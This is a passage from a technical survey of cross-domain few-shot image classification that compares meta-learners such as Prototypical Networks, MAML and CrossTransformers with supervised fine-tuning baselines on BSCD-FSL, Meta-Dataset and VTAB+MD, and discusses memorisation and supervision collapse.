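The random-weights row complicates that conclusion. This network was never trained on miniImageNet, so the four datasets cannot differ in how closely they resemble its training images. Its accuracy still drops from 79.9 per cent on CropDiseases to 24.6 on ChestX, barely above the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Much of the drop must therefore come from the datasets themselves, because leaf diseases are fairly easy to tell apart and lung diseases on an X-ray are hard, whatever the network was trained on before.

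The supervised networks' accuracy drops in the same order, so the drop alone is not evidence against meta-learning. A larger drop for the meta-learner than for the supervised baseline, as test images look less like the training images, would be. The next table gives the lead of fine-tuning all layers over Prototypical Networks, in percentage points.

| Dataset | 5-shot | 20-shot | 50-shot | Average |
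|---|---|---|---|---|
| CropDiseases | 9.5 | 7.4 | 6.9 | 7.9 |
| EuroSAT | 5.8 | 5.4 | 10.4 | 7.2 |
| ISIC | 8.5 | 9.8 | 14.5 | 10.9 |
| ChestX | 1.9 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.7 |

In percentage points, the gap does not grow steadily with distance. It is largest on skin lesions and smallest on X-rays, the most distant domain, where all methods score so low that there is little room for a gap.

The answer depends on how the gap is measured. Prototypical Networks made 2.4 times as many errors as fine-tuning on CropDiseases, 1.5 times as many on EuroSAT, 1.3 times on ISIC and 1.05 times on ChestX, so by this measure the gap shrinks as test images look less like the training images. If we count only accuracy above chance, which is 20 per cent, Prototypical Networks achieved 89 per cent of fine-tuning's score on CropDiseases and EuroSAT, 71 per cent on ISIC and 66 per cent on ChestX, so the gap grows. This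 is arguably the best of the three measures because it accounts for chance, but the ChestX figure compares 7 points above chance with 11, and there are only four datasets. The benchmark's evidence that meta-learners consistently do worse is much stronger than its evidence that the gap grows.

### More examples widen the gap

The number of examples has a clearer effect. Averaged over the four datasets, fine-tuning leads by 6.4 points at both 5 and 20 shots, and by 9.5 at 50. On EuroSAT, going from 20 to 50 examples per class raised fine-tuning's accuracy from 87.64 to 90.89 per cent, while that of Prototypical Networks fell from 82.27 to 80.48.

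The classifier may be part of the reason. Guo and colleagues also gave their supervised network a classifier that, like Prototypical Networks, represents each class by the mean of its support features. On EuroSAT it gained only 0.6 points between 20 and 50 shots, while a linear classifier gained more than three. They suggest that a single mean describes a class less well as examples accumulate, because its images may form several clusters. MetaOpt, whose classifier is linear, rose from 79.2 to 83.6 on EuroSAT over the same range and overtook Prototypical Networks. An averaging classifier explains why the gains level off, but not why Prototypical Networks got slightly worse.

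The ranking of methods is less settled with a single example per class, a setting Guo and colleagues did not test. Xu and colleagues collected published 1-shot results for ResNet-10 networks trained on miniImageNet. On EuroSAT, fine-tuning reaches 49.3 per cent accuracy, below all three metric-based methods: Matching Networks (50.7), Prototypical Networks (52.9) and Relation Networks (56.3). A meta-learner built on a graph neural network (GNN), which passes information between the images of an episode, reaches 63.7. On CropDiseases, fine-tuning beats the three metric-based methods, and only the GNN does better.

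These 1-shot wins may be partly due to a weak baseline. Oh, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning Based on Domain Similarity and Few-Shot Difficulty*, trained their own frozen baseline with the same kind of network and the same training set. At 1-shot, it reached 65.0 per cent on EuroSAT and 72.8 per cent on CropDiseases, higher than any meta-learner in the survey's collection.

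Differences between implementations also matter at 5 shots. Phoo and Hariharan (2020), in *Self-training for Few-shot Transfer Across Extreme Task Differences*, retrained the frozen supervised baseline with a different batch size and tested it on 80 per cent of the target images. It scored 80.3 per cent on EuroSAT, compared with 75.7 per cent for Guo and colleagues. That 4.6-point difference is nearly as large as the 5.8-point gap between fine-tuning and Prototypical Networks on the same dataset. On ChestX, Phoo and Hariharan found that all methods performed similarly.

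The choice of meta-learner also matters. Wang and Deng (2021), in *Cross-Domain Few-Shot Classification via Adversarial Task Augmentation*, tested the GNN on the four datasets after supervised pre-training. At 5-shot it scored 78.7 per cent on EuroSAT, three points above the frozen baseline of Guo and colleagues, and 42.5 on ISIC, one point below it. It also trailed on CropDiseases (83.1 against 87.5) and ChestX (23.9 against 25.4). A meta-learner pre-trained with supervision can therefore match a plain supervised network on some distant images, at least when compared with the weaker published version of the baseline.

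Fine-tuning on a few target images can also lower accuracy. In *Free Lunch to Meet the Gap*, it did so for FRN, a metric-based method, and the drop was largest on the datasets farthest from miniImageNet. The model probably overfitted to the few labelled images.

### Domain similarity and few-shot difficulty

A dataset can give low accuracy because it is unlike the training images or because its classes are hard to tell apart from a few examples. Oh and colleagues separated the two by measuring each on its own. They call the first domain similarity. A ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet turns each class, in both the source and the target dataset, into the average feature vector of its images. The earth mover's distance (EMD) is then the smallest average distance over which one would have to move the source classes to turn them into the target classes, with each class weighted by its number of images.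 The similarity is

$$\mathrm{Sim}=\exp(-0.01\cdot\mathrm{EMD})$$

The second quantity, few-shot difficulty, leaves the source dataset out. Oh and colleagues trained a network on 20 per cent of the target images, with their labels, and measured its 5-way accuracy (Acc, in per cent) on episodes from the other 80 per cent:

$$\mathrm{Diff}=\exp(-0.01\cdot\mathrm{Acc})$$

A network with 99 per cent accuracy gives a difficulty of 0.37, and one with 37 per cent accuracy gives 0.69. The accuracy is meant as an upper limit on what a few-shot learner could reach without any domain gap. This limit is generous because the network has already trained on other images of the test classes.

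The measured similarities give a different order from the one Guo and colleagues chose. EuroSAT was closest to the source images, followed by CropDiseases and ISIC at almost the same distance, with ChestX last. Oh and colleagues infer that semantic content and colour matter more than perspective. The ranking also depends on the network used to measure similarity. With the eight other networks they tried, ISIC was closer to ImageNet than CropDiseases was.

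According to the difficulty measure, most of the fall in accuracy can be explained without a domain gap. At 5-shot, a supervised network trained on miniImageNet was 64 points less accurate on ChestX than on CropDiseases (27.0 against 91.3 per cent). The network trained on labelled images from the target domain itself was 62 points less accurate (36.6 against 99.0 per cent). The four datasets ranked in the same order by accuracy for both networks.

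Oh and colleagues added four datasets closer to ImageNet: Places (scenes such as bedrooms and streets), CUB, Plantae (plant species) and Cars. The table lists all eight datasets, starting with the nearest to ImageNet, with 5-shot accuracies for ResNet-10. The difficulty measure is based on the accuracy in the third column. The networks in the last three columns were trained on miniImageNet.

| Dataset | EMD to miniImageNet | Trained on target images | Supervised, frozen | Matching Networks | Relation Networks |
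|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 17.5 | 77.4 | 72.9 | 63.2 | 63.3 |
| CUB | 19.4 | 60.3 | 58.1 | 51.4 | 57.8 |
| Plantae | 20.3 | 70.6 | 53.3 | 46.5 | 44.0 |
| Cars | 20.3 | 66.4 | 44.4 | 39.0 | 37.3 |
| EuroSAT | 21.1 | 95.4 | 84.0 | 64.5 | 61.3 |
| CropDiseases | 21.7 | 99.0 | 91.3 | 66.4 | 69.0 |
| ISIC | 22.2 | 56.9 | 40.8 | 36.7 | 39.4 |
| ChestX | 22.3 | 36.6 | 27.0 | 22.4 | 23.0 |

How much the test images differ from the training images predicts accuracy poorly on its own. The supervised network did far better on satellite images and diseased leaves than on birds or cars, which look more like its training images but are harder to tell apart.

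The difficulty measure has a flaw too, because it depends partly on how many labelled images the 20 per cent contains. For CUB that is about 2,350 photographs, or 12 per species. A ResNet-18 trained on them reached 64.0 per cent at 5-shot, whereas one trained on the full ImageNet, which includes about 59 bird classes, reached 83.9. The supposed upper limit for CUB is therefore well below what a network can achieve, and some of the dataset's measured difficulty comes from a shortage of training images.

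Oh and colleagues used the two quantities to compare supervised training on a source dataset with self-supervised training on a few thousand unlabelled target images, which teaches a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image. Self-supervision helped more on datasets that were less similar to the source or less difficult. It raised 5-shot accuracy from 91.3 to 97.2 per cent on CropDiseases but lowered it from 58.1 to 47.7 per cent on CUB. Neither quantity alone was enough to predict which method would do better. The supervised baseline is a modest standard on distant images, where it beats most meta-learners but its features transfer less well than those learned from unlabelled target images.

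How far the meta-learners fall behind also seems to depend on both how distant and how difficult the dataset is. The supervised network leads the better of Matching and Relation Networks by 22 points on CropDiseases and 20 on EuroSAT, which are distant but easy. On ISIC and ChestX, which are distant and hard, it leads by 1 and 4 points. On the four nearer datasets, its lead ranges from almost nothing on CUB to about 10 points on Places. The gap was large only where the images were unfamiliar and the classes were distinct enough for a good network to score well.

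The size of those two large leads is less certain than the pattern, because Oh and colleagues trained the supervised network themselves but took the meta-learners' scores from earlier papers. If the weaker frozen baseline of Guo and colleagues replaces that network, the leads shrink to 18 points on CropDiseases and 11 on EuroSAT. Prototypical Networks, which the table leaves out, trail that baseline by 8 points on CropDiseases and 2 on EuroSAT.

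## What do held-out datasets show when the training set is all of ImageNet?

Most meta-learners in the tests so far trained on miniImageNet, whose 64 base classes may be too few to learn from. Meta-Dataset, a benchmark by Triantafillou and colleagues, allows a better test because its models train on 712 classes of the full ImageNet, most with about 1,300 photographs. The models then classify images from nine other datasets. VTAB+MD, a 2021 follow-up, uses all 1,000 ImageNet classes for training and adds 18 test tasks.

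### Ten datasets and uneven episodes

| Dataset | Images | Training / validation / test classes |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | photographs of objects and animals | 712 / 158 / 130 |
| Omniglot | handwritten characters | 883 / 81 / 659 |
| Aircraft | aircraft models | 70 / 15 / 15 |
| Birds (CUB) | bird species | 140 / 30 / 30 |
| Textures | surfaces, sorted by texture | 33 / 7 / 7 |
| Quick Draw | quick line drawings | 241 / 52 / 52 |
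| Fungi | wild mushroom species | 994 / 200 / 200 |
| Flowers | flower species | 71 / 15 / 16 |
| Traffic Signs | German road signs | 0 / 0 / 43 |
| MSCOCO | objects cut out of everyday photographs | 0 / 40 / 40 |

Triantafillou and colleagues trained each method twice, once on ImageNet only and once on the training classes of the first eight datasets. Traffic Signs and MSCOCO supply no training images in either case. When a model trains on ImageNet only, the other nine datasets are held-out domains, and only the ImageNet test uses new classes from the training domain.

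The team split ImageNet by category. All the carnivores (dogs, cats, bears and so on) went to validation and all the devices to the test, so even the ImageNet test uses kinds of objects the model wasn't trained on. ImageNet's birds stayed in the training set, which matters for the results on CUB because CUB consists of bird photos.

Each episode takes its classes from one dataset, but it has no fixed size. The number of classes varies between 5 and 50, or up to as many as the dataset has. For ImageNet the program picks a category in the WordNet hierarchy and uses classes from within it, so some episodes contain only close relatives. For Omniglot it uses characters from a single alphabet. Each class gets the same number $q$ of query images, ten at most. The size of the support set is

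$$|S|=\min\Big\{500,\ \sum_{c}\big\lceil \beta\,\min(100,\,n_c-q)\big\rceil\Big\}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of images in class $c$ and $\beta$ is a random number between 0 and 1. Take an episode with 20 road signs and more than 110 photographs of each. If $\beta$ is 0.1, every class contributes ten images and the support set has 200. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the sum is 1,000, the cap cuts it to 500, and a class has 25 examples on average. Larger classes get a larger share, as they might in practice. These episodes therefore often contain far more labelled images than a 5-way 5-shot episode.

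The comparison covers the four meta-learners from 2016 and 2017, Proto-MAML, and two supervised baselines, k-NN and Finetune. k-NN gives each query the label of its most similar support image. Finetune trains a new output layer on the support set and can also update the layers below it. The team chose all settings by accuracy on ImageNet's validation classes, even for models trained on eight datasets.

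One of those settings was whether each meta-learner started from random weights or from the weights of an ImageNet classifier, so some of them are episodic learners with supervised pre-training. Pre-training often helped on natural photographs, and it helped MAML the most. It tended to hurt on Omniglot, Quick Draw and, to the team's surprise, Aircraft.

### A split decision on ImageNet features

The table gives average accuracy over 600 test episodes for models trained only on ImageNet. The 95 per cent margins of error are mostly about one percentage point. The last column is Prototypical Networks' accuracy minus Finetune's.

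| Test dataset | k-NN | Finetune | Prototypical Networks | Proto-MAML | Lead over Finetune |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 41.03 | 45.78 | 50.50 | 49.53 | +4.72 |
| Omniglot | 37.07 | 60.85 | 59.98 | 63.37 | −0.87 |
| Aircraft | 46.81 | 68.69 | 53.10 | 55.95 | −15.59 |
| Birds | 50.13 | 57.31 | 68.79 | 68.66 | +11.48 |
| Textures | 66.36 | 69.05 | 66.56 | 66.49 | −2.49 |
| Quick Draw | 32.06 | 42.60 | 48.96 | 51.52 | +6.36 |
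| Fungi | 36.16 | 38.20 | 39.71 | 39.96 | +1.51 |
| Flowers | 83.10 | 85.51 | 85.27 | 87.15 | −0.24 |
| Traffic Signs | 44.59 | 66.79 | 47.12 | 48.83 | −19.67 |
| MSCOCO | 30.38 | 34.86 | 41.00 | 43.74 | +6.14 |

Neither approach is better on every dataset. Finetune is far ahead on Aircraft and Traffic Signs, Prototypical Networks are well ahead on Birds, and several of the other gaps are small.

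Triantafillou and colleagues compare methods by their average rank over the ten datasets, counting two methods as tied when the margins of error can't separate them. Proto-MAML comes first (1.85), then Prototypical Networks (2.65) and Finetune (2.9). But ranks ignore the size of a lead, and Finetune's two wins are by the largest margins in the table. Averaged over the nine held-out datasets, Finetune's accuracy is 58.2 per cent, which is higher than Prototypical Networks' 56.7 and practically level with Proto-MAML's 58.4. The other meta-learners have worse average ranks, with first-order MAML at 3.7, Matching Networks at 4.65 and Relation Networks at 6.55, behind even k-NN (5.7).

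Prototypical Networks lead on Quick Draw, whose line drawings look nothing like ImageNet photographs, so how unfamiliar the images look doesn't explain which method does better on each dataset. A better guess is that ImageNet includes dozens of bird classes but very few kinds of aircraft or road sign, so the network's features already separate birds fairly well, while aircraft and road signs need distinctions it never had to make. Omniglot doesn't fit this explanation, because its characters are just as foreign to ImageNet and the two methods tie there.

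Finetune's lead seems to come from training on the support set. The k-NN baseline also learns its features by ordinary classification but skips this step, and Finetune beats it by 22 points on both Aircraft and Traffic Signs. Prototypical Networks match or beat k-NN on all ten datasets, so supervised features alone gave no advantage on Traffic Signs. The comparison between the two baselines is imperfect because the team tuned them separately.

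How the models compare also depends on the number of support images per class. Prototypical Networks and Proto-MAML do best with very few images and then level off, while Finetune, Matching Networks and MAML improve faster as images are added. Guo and colleagues found the same pattern between 5 and 50 shots. A benchmark with smaller support sets would probably have favoured Prototypical Networks more.

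MAML's accuracy can depend heavily on one setting. After a suggestion from outside the team, Triantafillou and colleagues raised MAML's inner step size from 0.01 to about 0.1. Accuracy rose on every dataset, by between 8 and 22 points for the models trained only on ImageNet. On Aircraft it rose from 34.5 to 56.2 per cent.

### What eight training datasets change

The next table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the training set grows from ImageNet alone to all eight datasets.

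| Test dataset | Finetune | Prototypical Networks | Proto-MAML |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | −2.70 | −6.00 | −3.01 |
| Omniglot | +10.26 | +19.58 | +19.32 |
| Aircraft | +3.34 | +18.04 | +19.28 |
| Birds | +2.51 | −1.78 | +1.22 |
| Textures | +0.09 | −1.38 | +1.76 |
| Quick Draw | +4.45 | +15.92 | +15.32 |
| Fungi | −0.04 | +0.55 | +2.03 |
| Flowers | −0.23 | +1.58 | +1.57 |
| Traffic Signs (held out) | −0.05 | −0.64 | +3.59 |
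| MSCOCO (held out) | +0.31 | −1.13 | −2.00 |

The meta-learners improved greatly on Omniglot, Aircraft and Quick Draw once their training included classes from those datasets. Prototypical Networks matched Finetune on Aircraft and beat it by 8 points on Omniglot and 18 on Quick Draw. Episodic training made good use of the added images, and Finetune gained much less from them.

The gains did not carry over to the two held-out datasets. All five meta-learners lost between 1 and 6 points of accuracy on MSCOCO. On Traffic Signs, the changes ranged from a loss of 8 points for MAML to a gain of 8 for Matching Networks, and Prototypical Networks still trailed Finetune by 20 points. In *Learning a Universal Template for Few-shot Dataset Generalization*, Triantafillou, Larochelle and colleagues (2021) use "weak generalization" for success on class-disjoint tests and "strong generalization" for success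 on held-out domains.

Accuracy on ImageNet fell for all seven methods when they were trained on several datasets. The dataset for each training episode was chosen uniformly at random, so only about one episode in eight came from ImageNet, which may be why the meta-learners did worse on it. Triantafillou and Dumoulin (2020), in *Announcing Meta-Dataset*, concluded that existing models had trouble using such mixed training data. Later methods do better with several training domains.

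### Inference-only baselines

Triantafillou and colleagues built "inference-only" baselines to separate the effect of episodic training from that of the classification rule. The Prototypical version works much like Classifier-Baseline, with ordinary supervised training and the nearest-prototype rule at test time. They made similar versions of Matching Networks and Proto-MAML, but could not do so for Relation Networks, whose comparison module has to learn from episodes.

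With ImageNet-only training, the meta-learned models usually did slightly better than their inference-only versions. With eight training datasets, the benefit often disappeared, and episodic training sometimes hurt performance. The paper shows these results only in charts. The results imply that much of Prototypical Networks' performance on ImageNet features, perhaps including their lead on Birds, came from the nearest-prototype rule.

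Li, Liu and Bilen (2021), in *Universal Representation Learning from Multiple Domains for Few-shot Classification*, trained a ResNet-18 as an ordinary classifier on the ImageNet part of Meta-Dataset and assigned queries to the nearest class mean. It beat the original Prototypical Networks on eight of the ten datasets, most clearly on MSCOCO (53.5 against 41.0 per cent). Prototypical Networks did better on Aircraft (53.1 against 49.5). The training recipes differ, so these differences can't be attributed entirely to episodic training, but on MSCOCO the meta-learner, which beat Finetune, does worse than this stronger supervised model. On Traffic Signs, the supervised network, which does not adapt, and Prototypical Networks were nearly equal (47.4 against 47.1), and both were nearly 20 points behind Finetune.

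In the Meta-Baseline paper, Chen and colleagues tested models trained on eight datasets on Traffic Signs. Their classifier scored 69.3 per cent before episodic training and 59.5 per cent after it. The drop is consistent with the inference-only results, but both scores are suspiciously high for methods that compare a query with class means. A common error in loading this dataset may explain them.

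### The Traffic Signs correction

The images in Traffic Signs come in runs of 30 consecutive video frames, each run showing one physical sign. Unless a program shuffles the images of each class before building episodes, support and query images are often neighbouring frames of the same sign, which makes them easy to match. The example code in Meta-Dataset's introductory notebook left out the shuffling, and other teams copied it. According to the GitHub bug report *No shuffling of examples in introduction notebook*, the resulting Traffic Signs scores were too high.

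The correction does not change the scores of Triantafillou and colleagues. Meta-Dataset's own training loop did shuffle the images, and the project's leaderboard still lists 66.79 for Finetune and 47.12 for Prototypical Networks, a gap of about 20 points.

The error did affect work by others. *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021) reports a similar fault in the code of SUR, a method that trains a separate supervised network on each dataset. Correcting it changed SUR's scores most on Traffic Signs. Li and colleagues re-ran several methods with the recommended shuffling and found little change, because their copy of the data was already shuffled. Their plain ImageNet classifier scored 47.4 per cent on Traffic Signs, against 66.2 for a similar classifier in the Meta-Baseline paper. Because the two models are so similar, the missing shuffle is a likely cause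 of the 19-point gap, though nobody has shown that it was.

### VTAB+MD

Researchers in transfer learning, who pre-train one large network and fine-tune it on each new task, had their own benchmarks, and their methods were rarely compared with meta-learning methods on the same tests. *A Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark to Compare Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches* (Dumoulin, Houlsby and colleagues, 2021) combined Meta-Dataset with the Visual Task Adaptation Benchmark (VTAB). VTAB has 19 tasks in three groups: natural photographs, specialised images such as satellite views and medical scans, and "structured" tasks such as counting the objects in a scene or judging a distance. For each task, the support set is 1,000 labelled images and the query set is the entire test set.

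The combined benchmark omits Flowers from Meta-Dataset and Textures from VTAB to avoid overlaps, and uses ImageNet only for training. That leaves eight Meta-Dataset sources and 18 VTAB tasks for evaluation. No VTAB images may be used in training.

The models trained only on ImageNet are either meta-learners or supervised models. The meta-learners are Prototypical Networks, Proto-MAML and CrossTransformers, which compares a query with the support images region by region. CrossTransformers trains from scratch on episodes, and in half of them the task is to recognise altered copies of a single image instead of a labelled class. These episodes are meant to counter supervision collapse, the loss of image information that the training classes did not require. The supervised models are MD-Transfer, which is Meta-Dataset's Finetune baseline with new settings, and Big Transfer (BiT), a transfer learning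 recipe. Both fine-tune the network on each task. An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Transfer and Meta Learning Approaches on a Unified Few-Shot Classification Benchmark* (2021), gives the full scores.

| Method | Network, image width | Meta-Dataset | VTAB natural | VTAB specialised | VTAB structured | VTAB all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prototypical Networks | ResNet-18, 126 | 53.80 | 46.90 | 59.45 | 29.62 | 42.01 |
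| Proto-MAML | ResNet-18, 126 | 57.06 | 50.35 | 72.77 | 30.08 | 46.33 |
| MD-Transfer | ResNet-18, 126 | 63.22 | 52.82 | 73.51 | 49.89 | 56.11 |
| BiT, small | ResNet-18, 126 | 68.04 | 65.97 | 77.84 | 53.13 | 62.90 |
| CrossTransformers | ResNet-34, 224 | 71.60 | 61.07 | 67.33 | 34.06 | 50.46 |
| BiT, large | ResNet-101x3, 224 | 75.06 | 72.25 | 82.04 | 57.89 | 68.04 |

The models in the first four rows use the same network size and image size, and among them both supervised models beat both meta-learners in every column. The small BiT model also beats Prototypical Networks on each of the 26 datasets. Prototypical Networks keep a small lead over MD-Transfer on Birds (64.8 against 61.2 per cent) and MSCOCO (41.1 against 39.7), much as they did over Finetune in the original benchmark. BiT scores 81.7 and 57.8 per cent on those two datasets. The meta-learners' earlier advantage on ImageNet-like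 photographs was therefore partly due to a weak supervised baseline.

The two supervised models also differ a lot. MD-Transfer scores 20 points lower than the small BiT model on Birds but 16 points higher on Traffic Signs (85.3 against 69.5). The gap between a meta-learner and a supervised baseline therefore depends heavily on which baseline a researcher picks.

CrossTransformers is the strongest case for meta-learning. It scored about the same as a BiT ResNet-18 at the same image size on the Meta-Dataset sources (71.60 against 71.48), and its wins came on the datasets least like ImageNet. It scored 84.6 per cent on Omniglot, 85.3 on Aircraft and 80.1 on Traffic Signs, where BiT scored 72.7, 73.6 and 75.4. On Omniglot and Traffic Signs it also beat a large BiT model that Dumoulin and colleagues had pre-trained on JFT, Google's collection of 300 million images. On VTAB, CrossTransformers beat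 MD-Transfer on natural photographs, but its success did not extend to the structured tasks, where it scored 34 per cent and MD-Transfer scored 50.

VTAB is a harder test for meta-learners both because its images are unfamiliar and because it provides 1,000 labelled images per task, which is plenty when there are few classes. SVHN, which consists of photographs of house numbers, has ten classes and so about 100 images per class. On it, MD-Transfer beat Prototypical Networks by 83.5 to 38.1 per cent. On Sun397, which has 397 kinds of scene and two or three images of each, Prototypical Networks did slightly better, with 17.7 per cent against 15.1. Sun397 also looks more like ImageNet, so this comparison can't separate the effect of images per class from that of unfamiliar images.

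The methods' settings were also chosen on different data. The meta-learners and MD-Transfer used settings chosen on Meta-Dataset's validation episodes, whereas for VTAB the team chose BiT's training length and learning rate using labelled images from the VTAB tasks themselves. This gave BiT some advantage, but it cannot explain MD-Transfer's lead.

Dumoulin and colleagues also looked at why Proto-MAML trailed MD-Transfer, even though both update their weights on the support set. Proto-MAML took 10 steps per task, compared with 100 for MD-Transfer. When they gave Proto-MAML settings close to MD-Transfer's, including the 100 steps, it improved on both benchmarks, with clear gains on Quick Draw and Traffic Signs. They inferred that their tuning procedure had left Proto-MAML with too little adaptation.

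As in the original benchmark, training on several datasets improved accuracy on the datasets that supplied training classes but not on held-out ones. When the training set grew from ImageNet to all seven permitted sources, Prototypical Networks rose from 53.8 to 60.3 per cent on the Meta-Dataset sources, most of which now supplied training classes. On VTAB, where every dataset stayed held out, they fell from 42.0 to 40.2 per cent. Proto-MAML gained 7 points on the Meta-Dataset sources and lost about 1 on VTAB.

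Supervised networks depend on their training domains as well. Dumoulin and colleagues removed the aircraft, bird and fungus classes from JFT, about 3 per cent of its images, and trained a ResNet-50 on the rest. Accuracy fell from 92.5 to 79.2 per cent on Birds and from 87.1 to 73.1 per cent on Aircraft. Removing only exact copies of test images did not change accuracy.

Larger images narrowed the gap for meta-learners but did not close it. *Memory Efficient Meta-Learning with Large Images* (2021) describes a way to use larger images in episodic training, which needs a lot of memory. With this method, the accuracy of the meta-learner Simple CNAPs rose from 68.4 to 73.9 per cent on the Meta-Dataset sources, ahead of a BiT ResNet-18 at 71.5. On VTAB it rose from 44.7 to 51.4 per cent but still trailed BiT at 64.3.

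Researchers still use Meta-Dataset, but rarely to study what models learn from ImageNet-only episodes. *Cross-domain Few-shot Learning with Task-specific Adapters* (2021) kept the ImageNet-only test, calling it single-domain learning, and added MNIST and two collections of small photographs, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, to the held-out datasets. *Few-shot Classification as Multi-instance Verification* (2025) dropped ImageNet from the test because most ready-made networks had already trained on all 1,000 of its classes. *Reclaiming Lost Text Layers for Source-Free Cross-Domain Few-Shot Learning* (2026) uses Meta-Dataset to compare ways of fine-tuning CLIP, a model pre-trained on images paired with text.

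## What does a meta-learner overfit to when all its tasks share a domain?

On Meta-Dataset, Prototypical Networks trained on ImageNet did well on birds and poorly on aircraft and road signs. This is probably overfitting, which can take more forms in a meta-learner than in an ordinary classifier. The meta-learner's features may suit the base classes but lack the information needed to distinguish other classes. It may also overfit to how its training tasks were constructed, and so fail on episodes constructed differently even when the images are familiar. Or it may memorise the training tasks and make predictions without using the support set. These problems have different causes, and memorisation is the easiest to rule out.

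### Memorisation

Yin, Tucker and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Learning without Memorization*, illustrate the problem with a network that estimates the angle of an object in a picture. Each object is one task. The correct angle is relative to a reference pose that differs from object to object, so for a new object only the support set reveals it. But there are just 50 training objects, and a network can learn to recognise each one and store its reference pose. It then solves the training tasks without the support set and does badly on new objects. Memorisation is complete when, for a query $x$ and weights $\theta$, the prediction $\hat y$ does not depend on the support set $S$ at all:

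$$I(\hat y;\,S\mid x,\theta)=0$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity gives no help in predicting the other.

Yin and colleagues reproduced the problem in image classification by giving every class one fixed label throughout training. If crabs are always class 3, the network can learn the label from the photograph alone. The table shows the percentage accuracy on new classes after this training. The penalty in the third row limits how much information about the training tasks MAML can store in the weights it doesn't update on the support set.

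| Method | Omniglot, 20-way 1-shot | Omniglot, 20-way 5-shot | miniImageNet, 5-way 1-shot | miniImageNet, 5-way 5-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| MAML | 7.8 | 50.7 | 26.3 | 41.6 |
| MAML with penalty | 83.3 | 94.1 | 43.6 | 53.8 |

With one example per class, MAML was barely better than guessing because meta-training had not made its inner update useful. If the starting weights $\theta$ already solve every training task, the loss on the support set and its gradient are close to zero. The adapted weights $\theta'$ then hardly differ from $\theta$, and meta-training does little to improve the update. Yin and colleagues confirmed this by measuring accuracy on the training tasks before the update. It was high for MAML and near chance for the version with the penalty.

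Memorisation differs from ordinary overfitting because the model can still classify new photographs of the training classes and fails only on new tasks. Ordinary remedies therefore help little. In the pose experiment, weight decay, which keeps weights small, reduced another meta-learner's error from 8.48 to 6.86, while the special penalty reduced it to 2.89.

Standard few-shot benchmarks shuffle the labels in every episode, so no fixed rule for labelling photographs can solve all the training tasks. Complete memorisation therefore can't explain why meta-learners trained on miniImageNet did badly on birds or skin lesions. Prototypical Networks are further protected from memorisation because they compute every class probability from the support set.

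Outside image classification, shuffling labels across tasks is often impossible. Yin and colleagues give the example of a system that suggests medicines from a patient's symptoms and treatment history, with each patient as one task. Nobody can assign medicines to symptoms at random, so the system may memorise the training patients and ignore a new patient's history. *Meta-Regularization by Enforcing Mutual-Exclusiveness* (2021) notes more generally that it is often difficult to guarantee that no single function solves all the tasks.

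### Overfitting to the family of tasks

Shuffled labels force a model to use the support set, but it may still learn to do so in a way that suits only one kind of episode. *Revisiting Meta-Learning as Supervised Learning* (Chao, Ye and colleagues, 2020) treats each task as a single training example. The input is a support set, the "label" is a good classifier for its classes, and the meta-learner is the function that maps one to the other. A meta-learner can then fail for the same reasons as an image classifier, because it trains on too few tasks or is tested on tasks from a different distribution.

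A meta-learner trained on miniImageNet can overfit to its training classes and to the make-up of its episodes. It trains on tens of thousands of episodes, but they all reuse the same 64 classes, as Setlur and colleagues pointed out. When it is tested on CUB, both the images and the make-up of the episodes change.

In *CrossTransformers*, Doersch, Gupta and Zisserman (2020) found that Prototypical Networks trained only on Meta-Dataset's ImageNet episodes, in which the classes may all be insects or all be vehicles, had trouble with the coarser distinctions that MSCOCO requires. This is evidence that the make-up of episodes matters by itself.

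Doersch and colleagues also found that the features were comparable only within a single episode. For example, a beetle and a Volkswagen Beetle could have the same features, because no training episode would contain both and the loss would never penalise the overlap. When they put ImageNet training images into random groups, each image's nearest neighbours in feature space were close to random, even though the network had trained on these classes. A second cause was batch normalisation, which rescales features by the mean and spread of all the images processed together, so the features of one image depended on the others in its support set.

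In this case the images were familiar and only their grouping was new, so the problem was the family of tasks. The dog test of Vinyals and colleagues, with its mixed training episodes, is roughly the reverse case. But not every change in the form of an episode does harm. When Chen and colleagues trained on 5-way episodes and tested on 20-way ones, the meta-learners lost no more accuracy than the Baseline. The similarity of the classes in an episode seems to matter more than their number, though few experiments have varied one without the other.

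### Supervision collapse

In supervision collapse, the network's features lose any information that its training classes do not require, including information that new classes may need.

The loss of a Prototypical Network shows why. Suppose the network maps every image of a base class to a single point, and the squared distance between any two of these points is $D$. In a 5-way episode each prototype then lies exactly on the point of its class. A query lies at distance 0 from the right prototype and at squared distance $D$ from the other four, so its loss is

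$$\log\!\big(1+4e^{-D}\big)$$

This is 0.90 for $D=1$, 0.07 for $D=4$ and 0.0002 for $D=10$. The loss can get arbitrarily close to zero while the features encode only the class. Any other information, such as whether the school bus stands in snow or sunshine, is at best useless for reducing this loss. With few support images it is usually harmful, because the five buses in the support set may differ from the average bus in such ways and so shift the prototype.

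To see whether this happens in practice, Doersch and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 Prototypical Network on the 712 training classes of ImageNet. To make its features comparable across episodes, they drew each episode's classes at random and replaced batch normalisation with a version that treats each image separately. They then took 130 images from each of the 712 training classes and the 130 test classes, and found the nine nearest neighbours, among these images, of images from the test classes.

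Only 5 per cent of these neighbours belonged to the same class as the query. With 842 classes, that is about 40 times the rate expected by chance, but still very low. In a sample of 1,000 queries, about two thirds had no neighbour of their own class, and more than half had at least two neighbours from the same wrong training class. For example, one screw's neighbours included single buckeyes, which are shiny brown seeds, and a pile of them. Matches were much better for queries from the training classes.

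Doersch and colleagues conclude that the network represents an unfamiliar image by whatever the image happens to share with one training class. Their experiment gives strong evidence that the features are poor on new classes, but it does not show that episodic training is the cause. It did not include an ordinary classifier for comparison, and the paper's Prototypical Networks generally started from a network pre-trained to classify the base classes, so pre-training may have caused some of the problem.

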